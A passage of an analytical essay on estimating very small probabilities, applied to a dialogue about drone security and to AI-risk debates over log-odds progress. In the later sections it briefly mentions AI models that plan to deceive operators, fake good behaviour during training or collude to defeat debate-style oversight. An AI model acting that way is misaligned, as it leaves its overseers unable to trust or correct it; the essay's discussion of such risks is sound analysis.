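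Coral also says that no programming language makes it even slightly difficult to write bad programs. When a commenter on MIRI's dialogue pointed to Mozilla's work on Rust, a language that prevents a class of errors, another commenter repeated Coral's remark almost word for word. Rust can't stop anyone from writing a bad program, but it does make some very common kinds hard to write.

Google's figures cover review times and reversed changes rather than whole projects, and they leave out the years Google spent preparing to use Rust. They count flaws that people found, so they don't measure success against any particular attacker. Android was also a mature product, while Coral's estimate is for novel projects. Writing a merchant drone's software entirely in Rust would not by itself prevent the drone from paying a thousand dollars for a box of stones.

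AI is also reducing the work needed to write proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by a researcher at the formal verification company Galois, describes using the AI tool Claude Code to write machine-checked proofs. The tool could complete many complex steps by itself but needed an expert to manage the project as a whole. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, also from Galois, argues that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification, so software makers could prove their code secure instead of racing to patch it. Galois sells this kind of work and has an interest in the conclusion, but later results support it.

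In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Other people had already written these libraries, and in some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found in them. This is a direct counterexample to the claim that security can't be added afterwards. Nine years earlier, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards had credited their field's progress partly to the decision not to verify existing code.

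Each proof covers only the property it states. For example, one set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. These proofs don't cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs. A proof also can't show that a drone's owners asked for the right property. Somebody still has to decide what "secure" means for a drone that haggles with strangers, and Coral thinks this part of the work needs a security mindset.

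Even if AI speeds up proofs, Coral's 50% figure might not change, because AI also helps a careless team write code faster. But if AI cuts a two-year project to two months, the 50% delay falls from a year to a month. Mr. Topaz might accept that even with a competitor close behind.

### One system, several attackers

So far, "secure" has meant different things in different studies. GAO's testers imitated mostly low-level to moderate attackers, while DARPA's hackers were experts with inside access. How well a system does can depend on the attacker. One weapon system in GAO's examples kept out remote users satisfactorily, but not insiders or outsiders who could physically get near it, such as visitors touring a ship.

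Partial security can defeat an opportunistic attacker, who will accept any victim and moves on when a system would take too much time. A determined attacker wants one particular system, will spend up to some large budget to break into it, and looks for whichever way in is still open.

A simple model shows what this does to the success curve. Suppose the odds that a system resists an attacker are equal to the effort needed to break in divided by the effort that the attacker is willing to spend. Mr. Topaz's drones take six minutes to rob. A passing thief will spend an hour, a criminal gang 100 hours, and a government 100,000 hours, which is about 50 person-years. The numbers are invented, but they give the following chances of resisting each attacker:

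| Effort needed to break in | Passing thief | Criminal gang | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes (as built) | 9% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 30 minutes (five times as hard) | 33% | 0.5% | 5 in a million |
| 10 hours (100 times as hard) | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 hours (10,000 times as hard) | 99.9% | 91% | 1% |

Each column is a logistic curve in the logarithm of the effort needed, and the three curves differ only in where they start. Coral's tips improve the odds fivefold, which raises the drones' chance by 24 percentage points against a thief but by practically nothing against a government. Coral's million-to-one odds and Amber's hope of a useful improvement can therefore both be right about the same drones, depending on the attacker.

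A Pentagon test official made a similar point to GAO about the password that testers guessed in nine seconds. The official didn't consider the time needed to guess a password a useful measure of security, because a determined enemy can spend months or years on an attack, so it hardly matters whether the password takes hours or days to break. That time does matter a great deal against a thief who has only an hour.

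A real system faces all of its attackers at once, so its owner has to know which losses are survivable. The first commenter on MIRI's second dialogue, who had worked for a fraud-prevention consulting company, used banks as an example. Identity thieves already know most people's credit card details, the commenter wrote, but banks can reimburse the victims and treat fraud as a small yearly cost. Banks would go out of business if fraud grew a hundredfold, but they consider that unlikely. For such a firm, moderate security against common thieves is worth paying for even if a government could break in at any time.

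Another commenter was less comfortable with this and worried that small holes might unexpectedly grow. Mr. Topaz has particular reason to worry, because he couldn't reimburse his customers after one very bad day. If a single determined attacker can ruin the company, Coral's all-or-nothing view applies, because the company's chance of survival is no better than its chance against that attacker, however many thieves it turns away. But if determined attackers have no interest in merchant drones, the tips are well worth giving.

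A better AI model can also move an attacker into a different column. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. Defenders can use such a model to find their own flaws first, but a thief can use one too. If the model made one hour of the thief's time worth 100, the thief would belong in the gang's column, and the drones would have to become 100 times as hard to rob to keep their original 9% chance.

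## How sure one must be that a project is near zero

In a comment on the dialogue, John_Maxwell asked whether Coral thought she could make a million predictions like the one about Mr. Topaz and be wrong about only one. John_Maxwell would rather trust a more self-sceptical person to write secure software, since doubting one's own models is a big part of security mindset. The objection follows from Coral's own standard, because her million-to-one odds also rest on unestablished assumptions about a man she has never met.

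### A million predictions

Yudkowsky had proposed the same test almost ten years earlier. In *Infinite Certainty*, an essay from January 2008, he explains that being 99.9999% sure of something means being able to make a million independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might be able to reach 99.99% confidence that 2 + 2 = 4, but he doubts that they could for "53 is a prime number", because he expects that a person making 10,000 independent statements of that kind would be wrong more than once. By this standard, Coral is more confident that Mr. Topaz will fail than Yudkowsky thinks people can be that 53 is prime.

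Coral could reply that it is easy to be right when predicting that a rare event won't happen. Anyone who told a million holders of lottery tickets that they wouldn't win the jackpot would make very few mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about estimating the risk of unlikely catastrophes, makes a similar point and credits it to Yudkowsky: if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million, they couldn't run lotteries. So odds of a million to one aren't absurd in themselves. But the people who run a lottery know exactly how the draw works, and Coral has only a rough theory of how companies work.

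The test in *Infinite Certainty* also requires independent predictions, which Coral's wouldn't be. If she predicted failure for a million companies like Mr. Topaz's, she would rely on the same theory about leaders every time. She might make one mistake if the theory were right, but she would make 150,000 if it were wrong and 15% of such companies succeeded. Someone who gives the theory a 5% chance of being wrong in that way should expect her to make about 7,500 mistakes on average.

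Coral's conclusion doesn't require odds as long as a million to one, though. If help multiplies the odds of success by five, the gain stays under one percentage point when the starting chance is below about one in 400. Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* treats log odds as the natural way to compare degrees of confidence. Starting from even odds, it takes almost 20 bits of evidence to reach one in a million, more than twice the almost 9 bits it takes to reach one in 400.

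### How often people are right when they feel certain

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published a series of experiments on extreme confidence. In some, volunteers saw pairs of causes of death, such as homicide and suicide, and chose the one that killed more people in the United States. They then gave the odds that their answer was correct. Odds make it much easier than percentages to express degrees of confidence above 99%.

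Depending on the experiment, the volunteers were right 81% to 88% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, and 90% to 96% of the time when they gave odds of 1,000,000 to 1. A well-calibrated person would be wrong once in a million answers given at the higher odds, but the volunteers were wrong once in every 10 to 25. They also trusted their odds enough to bet money on them.

These error rates don't apply directly to Coral. The volunteers were answering quiz questions on which plausible reasoning could easily mislead them. Homicides get more news coverage than suicides, for instance, but suicides are more common. Each question also had only two answers, so a person who knew nothing would be right half the time. Coral is predicting that something difficult won't happen. If only one company in a hundred succeeds at it, a person who always predicts failure will be right 99% of the time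 without knowing anything about the companies.

Coral is also supposed to be a professional, and some professionals do much better than these volunteers. Expert bridge players and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence. They make many similar judgements and soon find out whether they were right. Coral can't do this with novel projects, which are rare by definition and take years to succeed or fail.

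Knowledge of a subject can't replace that kind of feedback. Yudkowsky (2008), in a book chapter on biases in judging global risks, imagines the world's leading expert on an explosive that a strong radio signal can set off. The expert is 99% confident that the signal would have to be stronger than 500 terawatts, and calls 10 terawatts "impossible". Yudkowsky uses the example to warn about experts who make their ranges too narrow. Coral sounds rather like this expert when she compares Mr. Topaz's chances to the chance of the Moon turning into goat cheese.

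The 1977 experiments are good evidence that a feeling of near-certainty is worth little by itself, but they don't show that Mr. Topaz's chance is higher than one in 400. *Infinite Certainty* also warns that people tend to bring up calibration research against opinions they dislike and forget it when they consider their own. Amber has no better forecasting record than Coral.

### What evidence would be enough

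Coral could in principle justify her odds by counting failures among companies like Mr. Topaz's. If she had watched 300 such companies and all of them had failed, she could be 95% confident that such a company's chance of success was below 1%. To be equally confident that it was below one in 400, she would need about 1,200 failures in a row, and for one in a million she would need about three million. That many companies have never attempted anything like merchant drones.

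Coral could instead start from a general figure and adjust it for what Amber has told her. Suppose that one company in a thousand succeeds at a security problem this hard. For Coral to lower that to one in a million, what she knows about Mr. Topaz must be a thousand times as common among leaders who fail as among leaders who succeed. If one in ten leaders who fail would have dismissed Amber's worry as he did, then only one in 10,000 leaders who succeed could have done so, and nobody has studied enough successful leaders to know whether the rate is that low.

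John_Maxwell asked how long Coral had spent looking for cases that don't fit her theory, such as PayPal, whose founders hadn't expected fraud to be a problem. If one in a hundred successful leaders had started out as dismissive as Mr. Topaz, his remark would lower his chance of success only from one in a thousand to about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times Coral's figure but still low enough for her conclusion. If the starting figure for projects in general were 5% instead, the same remark would lower his chance to about 0.5%, which is too high for her conclusion. Her argument therefore depends mostly on the starting figure, and her only support for it is her impression of how insecure the Internet is.

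A third way to reach a very low probability is to multiply several probabilities. This is how a one-in-ten chance of meeting each of Yudkowsky's six requirements for an AGI project became a one-in-a-million chance of meeting them all. Yudkowsky himself has criticised this style of reasoning as the "multiple stage fallacy", because anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the requirements are linked so that a project meets either all six or none, and that in this case it has a 10% chance of meeting them all. The overall chance is then about 0.5%, or 5,000 times one in a million.

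### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues deal with this problem in general. They consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors have really estimated the chance of the catastrophe if their argument is sound, and a reader also has to allow for the possibility that it isn't. For Coral's case, the formula is

P(success) = P(sound) × P(success if sound) + P(unsound) × P(success if unsound).

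In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than such an unlikely accident.

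Flawed arguments are common even among careful people. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. This is only a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, because a paper can be wrong without being bad enough to retract. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

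"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws into three kinds. The calculation may contain a mistake, the model may leave out something important, or the underlying theory may be false. Coral's arithmetic is fine, but her model of Mr. Topaz comes entirely from Amber, who may have misrepresented him. If there is a 1% chance that Amber did, and the real Mr. Topaz has a 1% chance of success, this possibility alone adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which is a hundred times Coral's estimate. Her theory that a leader without ordinary paranoia can't produce a secure system could also be wrong.

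Physicists have had the same trouble with much better theories. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, an analysis put the risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in the analysis, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but none of the experts had noticed the flaw.

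*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses how courts should treat estimates of very small risks. It reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^(−40) at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. The chance that such an estimate is mistaken is far larger than the estimate itself, so it is a poor guide to the actual risk.

An independent second argument can help a great deal. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using three arguments, all of which would have to fail for the Earth to be in danger. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, as a dangerous one would have to. And if they could, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

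Coral also has several arguments, but most of them rule out different ways Mr. Topaz could succeed. He might learn the skill, hire somebody who has it, defer to an adviser, or let engineers rebuild the system later. Coral has a separate argument against each possibility, and she needs all of them to hold. If each is 90% reliable and they are independent, there is about a 34% chance that at least one is wrong. Mr. Topaz could still fail in that case, but his chance of success would no longer be one in a million.

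### Averaging over where the project might be

Suppose Amber thinks Coral is probably right. She gives 95% to the view that Mr. Topaz has one chance in a million, and 5% to the view that he has a 15% chance, which is Coral's own figure for a project worth helping. Her overall estimate is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 0.0075,

or about 0.75%. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that Coral is wrong.

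Suppose that Coral's tips multiply the odds of success by five in either case. The chance of success then rises from one in a million to five in a million if she is right, and from 15% to about 47% if she is wrong. The overall chance rises from 0.75% to 2.34%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points, which is about 4,000 times the gain for a project that is certainly at the bottom of the curve.

The result depends on how confident Amber is in Coral's placement:

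| Confidence that the chance is one in a million, not 15% | Overall chance | Gain from the tips | Compared with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0004 points | 1 |
| 99.99% | 0.0016% | 0.0036 points | 9 times |
| 99.9% | 0.015% | 0.03 points | 80 times |
| 99% | 0.15% | 0.3 points | 800 times |
| 95% | 0.75% | 1.6 points | 4,000 times |
| 90% | 1.5% | 3.2 points | 8,000 times |

If a gain below one point counts as negligible, Amber has to be about 97% sure that Coral is right. That much confidence isn't outrageous in a case as bad as Mr. Topaz's. But if the stakes are high enough for a tenth of a point to matter, she has to be about 99.7% sure, and the error rates from 1977 suggest that few people should be that sure of anything they can't check.

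Amber's estimate of 0.75% is an average of two possible positions on the logistic curve, neither of which is near 0.75%. The tips move Mr. Topaz along the curve from whichever position he is actually in, so Amber can't calculate these gains by treating the project as if it sat at 0.75%. Multiplying the odds at 0.75% by five would give 3.6%, but the correct answer is 2.3%. Tips that multiply the odds by five in each case multiply the overall odds by only about three.

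It is harder to tell where a partly competent project sits on the curve than where Mr. Topaz's does, so averaging over the possibilities makes a bigger difference. Suppose someone gives a 70% probability to the project having a one in 100,000 chance of success, 20% to a 1% chance, and 10% to a 15% chance. This person thinks the project is probably hopeless, but the same help, which multiplies the odds of success by five, still adds about four percentage points to its average chance. To dismiss the help as nearly worthless, they would have to be far surer that the project is near zero than the mixed evidence on retrofits and reformed leaders justifies.

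*Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a Secular Solstice speech that discusses the logistic success curve, draws the same distinction for people who are pessimistic about the future. The speaker asks the audience not to confuse the probability of a good outcome under their best model with their overall probability, which can be considerably higher.

Ord and colleagues accept that their averaging argument could be mistaken, but point out that this possibility makes surprisingly little difference. If there is a 90% chance that Amber should accept Coral's figure and a 10% chance that she should use 0.75%, her estimate is still 0.075%, or 750 times Coral's.

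### Surprises usually make things worse

Yudkowsky returned to the question in an April 2022 essay about AI, in which he also proposed measuring progress by humanity's log odds of survival. He accepts that his model will be wrong in many ways, but he doesn't expect these errors to help much. When engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket usually explodes even earlier than they feared, rather than going where they wanted on half the fuel. He expects alignment to resemble rocketry and computer security in this respect.

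*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives a similar reason for expecting trouble with artificial superintelligence (ASI). Engineers build each space probe specially for its mission, so each mission is a new chance for something to go wrong. Before NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, a manager could have pointed to vacuum chamber tests, experience with earlier probes and well-understood laws of physics, but these did not make up for the ways in which the mission was new.

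This is a good reason to give little weight to pleasant surprises, but it doesn't bring the average back to one in a million. Ord and colleagues answer a similar objection, that extra uncertainty could as easily lower a probability as raise it. They reply that when an estimate is already extremely low, almost any other value is higher. Learning that Mr. Topaz's task is easier than Coral thought can add many percentage points to the estimate, while learning that it is harder can subtract at most one in a million.

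Suppose there is a 30% chance that Coral has misjudged the project, and that in 99 out of 100 such cases it is worse off than she thinks. That leaves a 0.3% chance that Mr. Topaz is in the case where he has a 15% chance of success. Coral's tips would still add about a tenth of a percentage point to his overall chance, some 240 times what they would add if she were certainly right. Amber would have to decide whether that gain, which is more than the 0.0% Coral gives her, is worth the trouble.

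A more damaging version of the reply concerns the 15%. Yudkowsky writes that if a plan in a complicated, untested field seems at first to have a 40% chance of working, its real chance is 0%. People tend to leave out the problems they haven't thought of. If Amber arrived at 15% by imagining how things might go well, she should lower that estimate too. If she lowers it to 1% and keeps the 5% weight, the gain from the tips falls from 1.6 points to 0.2. Lowering it all the way to 0% would need its own justification, though, and would raise the question of calibration again.

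### Whether the help works in the favourable case

The example also assumes that the tips multiply the odds by five whether or not Coral is right, which may be false. If Mr. Topaz really has a 15% chance, it may be because he is already doing most of what Coral would suggest. Perhaps he has a competent security team that he never mentioned to Amber. The tips might then improve his odds by only a fifth, raising his chance from 15% to 17.5%. With a 5% weight on this case, the overall gain is about 0.12 percentage points instead of 1.6.

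Coral expects little from the tips mainly because she expects Mr. Topaz to resist them. If Amber has misrepresented him and he is willing to listen, Coral could do much more than give him a few tips. His willingness to listen would put him higher on the curve and also make him easier to help.

Amber can find out which of these is true without settling the whole dispute. She could ask who reviews the drones' code, or give Mr. Topaz one small recommendation. If he follows it and asks for more, he probably isn't the man Coral has in mind. If he is offended, Amber can stop there. Coral's own conversation with him would also be a useful test, even if the advice failed.

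### Amber's proposal to assume Coral is wrong

In MIRI's dialogue, Amber notices that she is unlikely to win if everything Coral says is true. Any victory would therefore come in a world where Coral is mistaken, so perhaps she should assume Coral is mistaken. When Coral asks whether she says this often, Amber answers that she does whenever victory starts to seem unlikely enough.

Coral is appalled. She can just about imagine someone making such an assumption once in a lifetime, but anyone who does it repeatedly will soon be planning for a world that is almost certainly not real. If the assumptions are independent and each has a 5% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is one in 8,000 for three assumptions and about one in three million for five. Coral thinks people plan better when they face how bad the situation is.

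Yudkowsky repeats this reply in the 2022 essay and adds that people who reason like Amber usually don't keep count of their assumptions. They also tend to assume one particular piece of good luck, when a different kind may arrive. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because people kept working on the problem as it really was, and so were ready to use an unexpected opportunity. He also says that desperate schemes often do harm and take resources away from more sensible work.

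This is a strong reply to Amber, but it doesn't answer the averaging argument. Someone who averages still believes that Coral is probably right, and weights the other possibility by how likely it is. Suppose again that secure drones would be worth a billion dollars. If Coral is certainly right, her tips are worth $4,000. If Amber assumes that Coral is wrong and that Mr. Topaz has a 15% chance, she will value them at $319 million. With 95% confidence in Coral, the average is about $16 million. Amber would therefore pay up to 20 times too much if she assumed Coral was wrong, and almost nothing if she shared Coral's certainty.

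The difference also matters when a plan would do harm if Coral is right. Suppose Amber could get Mr. Topaz more money by telling investors that he is now taking security seriously. In the favourable case, the money might help him finish a secure product, but in the likely case it would help him release insecure drones sooner and ruin the market for everyone else. Amber would overlook that harm if she had assumed the likely case away, but if she averaged over both cases, she would give it 95% of the weight.

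Amber's idea is partly right, however, because more than 99.9% of the benefit from Coral's tips in the averaging example comes from the case in which Coral is wrong. If Amber must choose between two sets of tips that cost the same and do no harm, she should choose the one that would work better in that case.

In card games, an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win, and a player who is far behind may play as though that card will come. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the 2022 essay, Jeffrey Ladish recommends this attitude to people working on AI risk. He accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that humanity's prospects are very poor and that people should try to improve the log odds of survival.

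One reader objected that a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, while people facing a new technology don't know what their outs are. The reader added that if one out is that the next few turns will be less devastating than expected, playing sensibly in general usually works better than betting everything on one card. For Amber, that would mean giving Mr. Topaz advice that is useful under several explanations of why Coral might be wrong, and keeping enough money in reserve in case Coral is right.

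## Counting progress in log odds

In the 2022 essay that Ladish was answering, Yudkowsky drew a different practical conclusion from the logistic curve than Coral had. He announced MIRI's new "Death With Dignity" strategy and placed humanity as a whole where Coral had placed Mr. Topaz on the curve. Nobody had solved alignment, and he thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". Coral's advice at such odds was to spend the effort on something else. But there is no better-run alternative to humanity to work on, so Yudkowsky needed a reason to keep going.

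Yudkowsky suggested changing the unit of progress to humanity's log odds of survival. He called this measure dignity, and said people working on AI risk should try to help humanity die with more of it. A project that doubles the odds of survival adds one bit, however low the odds were. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits from enough people would mean survival, but told readers not to count on it. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, and further bad news to make the situation look even worse.

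The essay came out on 1 April. At the end, a reader asks whether it was all an April Fools' joke and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", which confused many people. A colleague at MIRI then posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time, had endorsed. It said that only the title and the last answer were jokes and that Yudkowsky believed the rest, though he didn't mean "0%" literally. Ladish pointed out that Yudkowsky had used the phrase repeatedly in conversations the year before.

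The clarification also denied that everyone at MIRI put the chance of success below 5%. In a survey a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These five may not be typical, but even the most pessimistic of them wasn't at the bottom of the curve in Coral's sense. A fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 2% chance of success to about 9%, and a 30% chance to 68%.

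Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also disagreed with Yudkowsky about the odds. He argued in *Success without dignity* that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows in size or influence. But people can measure progress in log odds, as Yudkowsky does, without accepting his estimate.

### Nine fivefold gains

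Odds of a million to one against are 19.9 bits short of even odds. Coral's fivefold improvement is worth 2.3 bits, so nine of them are enough to pass even odds:

| Fivefold gains so far | Bits added | Chance of success | Added by the latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 5 in a million | 0.0004 points |
| 5 | 11.6 | 0.3% | 0.2 points |
| 7 | 16.3 | 7% | 6 points |
| 8 | 18.6 | 28% | 21 points |
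| 9 | 20.9 | 66% | 38 points |

The ninth gain seems to account for most of the increase in the chance of success, but only because it comes last. If any one of the nine were missing, the chance would be 28%.

Coral's 0.0% is therefore the value of a gain that nobody else adds to, and the value of a small contribution depends heavily on how many other people contribute. Suppose eight other people each have an even chance of improving the odds fivefold. A ninth person who is certain to do so will raise the chance of success by about 1.8 percentage points on average, more than 4,000 times as much as the same gain would alone.

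This doesn't help Mr. Topaz much, because he will accept only a few tips. It matters more for a problem that many people can work on separately, provided their gains add up.

### Gains that overlap or fail together

Gains in bits add up only if they are independent, meaning that each one multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the others have happened. This is roughly true when an outcome requires several independent conditions and its overall probability is small, because its log odds are then close to the sum of the logarithms of the separate probabilities. Howes gives this formula when considering the steps by which a disaster could lead to extinction, but it also fits a project that has to meet several requirements. Doubling the chance of meeting any one of them adds about one bit.

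Even then, each requirement can contribute only a limited number of bits. A requirement that the project already has an 80% chance of meeting can contribute only another third of a bit, because its probability can't go above 100%. To gain 20 bits, people have to find the requirements that the project is likely to miss.

Gains can also overlap. Two reviewers who look for the same kind of flaw will find many of the same flaws, so the second adds less than the first. If half of every gain after the first duplicates earlier work, passing even odds takes 17 fivefold gains instead of nine. If each gain has a fifth fewer bits than the one before, the total never exceeds 11.6 bits and the chance of success stays below about 0.3%, however many gains there are.

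A shared point of failure can do even more damage. Yudkowsky's essay contains an example, though he doesn't present it as one. He imagines researchers who study the inside of an AI model and find signs that it may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they can do about it, learn that nobody knows, and carry on because competitors are close behind. If there is only a 1% chance that the managers would act on any warning, the chance of success by this route is at most 1%, even if nine teams each make the warnings much better.

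Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is still 10%. Measured in bits, the odds of safety are 33 bits above even odds in the first case and about three in the second.

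Dung and Mai then compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways that such techniques could fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train AI:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses another AI's ratings, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.

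All three techniques could fail in five of the same ways. For example, each could break down if AI abilities advance too far or too suddenly, or if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour. The second and third could also fail if AI systems collude. Counting each technique as a separate gain would therefore badly overestimate the total.

Other pairs of techniques have fewer failures in common. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, is vulnerable to early deception but not to collusion. Dung and Mai think the two together would cover almost all of the seven failures, if they can be combined. Adding bits requires this kind of checking, although Dung and Mai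 call their analysis exploratory and base it on argument rather than tests.

Engineers have to check ordinary safety equipment in the same way. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a paper about the Large Hadron Collider, Sakharov (2026) warns that two barriers aren't necessarily independent, and that even a small common cause can dominate the chance that both fail. If each barrier fails once in a thousand times, two independent barriers would both fail once in a million. A one-in-10,000 chance of a power cut that disables both would make joint failure about a hundred times as likely.

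### Agreeing on progress while disagreeing about the odds

Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky that he disagreed with most of the essay's empirical claims and disliked most of its words. But he liked the idea of valuing work by the log odds it adds, mainly because it helps people with very different expectations talk to each other.

In Christiano's example, Yudkowsky thinks there is a 99% risk of doom and Christiano thinks there is a 20% risk. Researchers then make a breakthrough that both consider incredibly important. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10% and Yudkowsky's to 98%. In log odds, Christiano has moved 1.2 bits and Yudkowsky 1.0, so they nearly agree about how much the breakthrough helps. They seem to disagree about it when the changes are measured in probability, because Christiano's estimate has halved while Yudkowsky's has fallen by only about a hundredth. What they disagree about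 is how bad things were to begin with.

Christiano also thought log odds were the right way for a pessimist to prepare for pleasant surprises, and he tentatively thought they gave better intuitions about which projects do more. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people often doom themselves at the start by deciding that any hope must lie in one plan. Someone who measures progress in bits can improve the odds without picking a plan.

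Another commenter in the same discussion gave the example of two people trying to open a combination lock in the dark, where they can't see how many dials it has. They learn that the first digit is 3. Each digit has ten possible values, so learning one gives them log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Both can agree that they have made 3.3 bits of progress, even if an optimist who thinks the lock has three dials believes they need another 6.6 bits and a pessimist who thinks it has ten believes they need another 29.9.

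The lock makes counting look easier than it is in AI research, because its digits are independent, a known digit stays known, and both people are sure that it is correct. A third commenter compared the problem to swimming ashore after a plane crash without knowing how far away the shore is. This comparison also simplifies the problem, by assuming that the swimmers know which direction to swim.

*Playing in the dark*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people working on AI safety have no reliable way to measure progress towards their goal. It compares them to the Whiz Kids, the American defence analysts who tracked casualties, sorties and kill ratios in Vietnam. Those numbers improved, but the United States still lost the war. AI safety benchmarks and evaluations may likewise improve without showing how close anyone is to the goal. If this is right, two people could agree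 that a result is worth one bit and both be wrong, perhaps even about whether the result helps at all.

Christiano's argument is a good reason to state and compare opinions in log odds, but doing so doesn't make the opinions accurate. Howes was also unsure about using the scale to set budgets, because he wanted each step to be worth the same amount of money and had no strong reason to think this was true of log odds. It isn't true for a single project, because a step near even odds raises the probability of success much more than a step at the bottom of the curve.

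### The objection from lotteries

One commenter objected that anyone who tries to maximise average log odds will choose incoherently. Suppose one plan gives humanity a sure 0.5% chance of survival, and another is an even lottery between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The lottery is better because its overall chance is 0.55%, but its average log odds are lower. A 0.1% chance is −9.96 bits and a 1% chance is −6.63 bits, which average to −8.30 bits, while a sure 0.5% chance is −7.64 bits.

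If the same person first averages the lottery into a single chance of 0.55% and then takes the log odds, the result is −7.50 bits and they prefer the lottery. Their preference between the same two plans therefore depends on whether they take the logarithm before or after averaging.

The usual theory of rational choice, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, doesn't allow this. If survival and extinction are the only outcomes that matter, a consistent person values a plan with survival probability p at p times the value of survival plus (1 − p) times the value of extinction. This value increases with p, so they should choose the plan with the higher overall probability of survival.

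The commenter pointed out that maximising average log odds could even make someone avoid useful information. Suppose a person estimates the chance of survival at 0.55%, and a free test would show whether it is really 0.1% or 1%. Taking the test lowers the average log odds from −7.50 bits to −8.30, so a person who cared only about the average would refuse it, even though the test harms nobody and might help people plan.

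The problem also affects Amber's choice of advice for Mr. Topaz. Suppose again that she puts 95% probability on his chance of success being one in a million and 5% on its being 15%. She can buy one of two sets of tips. The first multiplies his odds by five only if he is at the bottom of the curve, and the second does so only if he isn't. The first adds 2.2 bits on average and the second only 0.12. Amber would buy the first set if she went by average bits, but the second raises his overall chance of success by 1.6 percentage points, about 4,000 times as much as the first.

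The objection is correct about averaging log odds, but it doesn't apply to using them as a unit. If Amber first calculates an overall probability for each plan, converting those probabilities to log odds can't change how the plans rank. As another commenter remarked, people can measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally.

### Betting a fraction of one's money

Yudkowsky replied that playing for log odds makes sense in the short term for the same reason that a sensible gambler bets only a fraction of their money. He gave the example of a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything you have and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. The bet gains 2% on average, but someone who takes it ten times in a row has about a one-in-840 chance of avoiding bankruptcy, so a gambler who expects other good bets later should refuse it.

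The rule for choosing the fraction is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. It tells the gambler to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. At Yudkowsky's odds, the best stake is 2% of their money each time. Wealth after many bets is a product of the separate results, so its logarithm is a sum. *Optimal Betting* (2025) explains that the criterion follows from applying the law of large numbers to this logarithm. Over enough bets, the average change in the logarithm per bet approaches its expected value, so the gambler with the highest expected logarithm almost certainly ends up ahead. At a 2% stake, though, doubling one's money typically takes about 3,500 bets.

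*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) also calls the rule "myopic" because the gambler can look at one period at a time and still get the best long-run growth. Yudkowsky likewise wanted people to pursue bits from day to day because that would serve the long-term goal, which was still the probability of survival. His own effort seems to have followed the probability. He wrote that he had worked hardest when humanity's chance seemed to be around 50%, where the curve is steeper, and was now trying a little less hard.

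He listed three conditions for the analogy:

1. There will be more opportunities to multiply the odds.
2. There won't be later opportunities to gain a lump sum of probability, such as ten percentage points at once.
3. The opportunities continue until returns diminish, which on the logistic curve means getting well up from the bottom.

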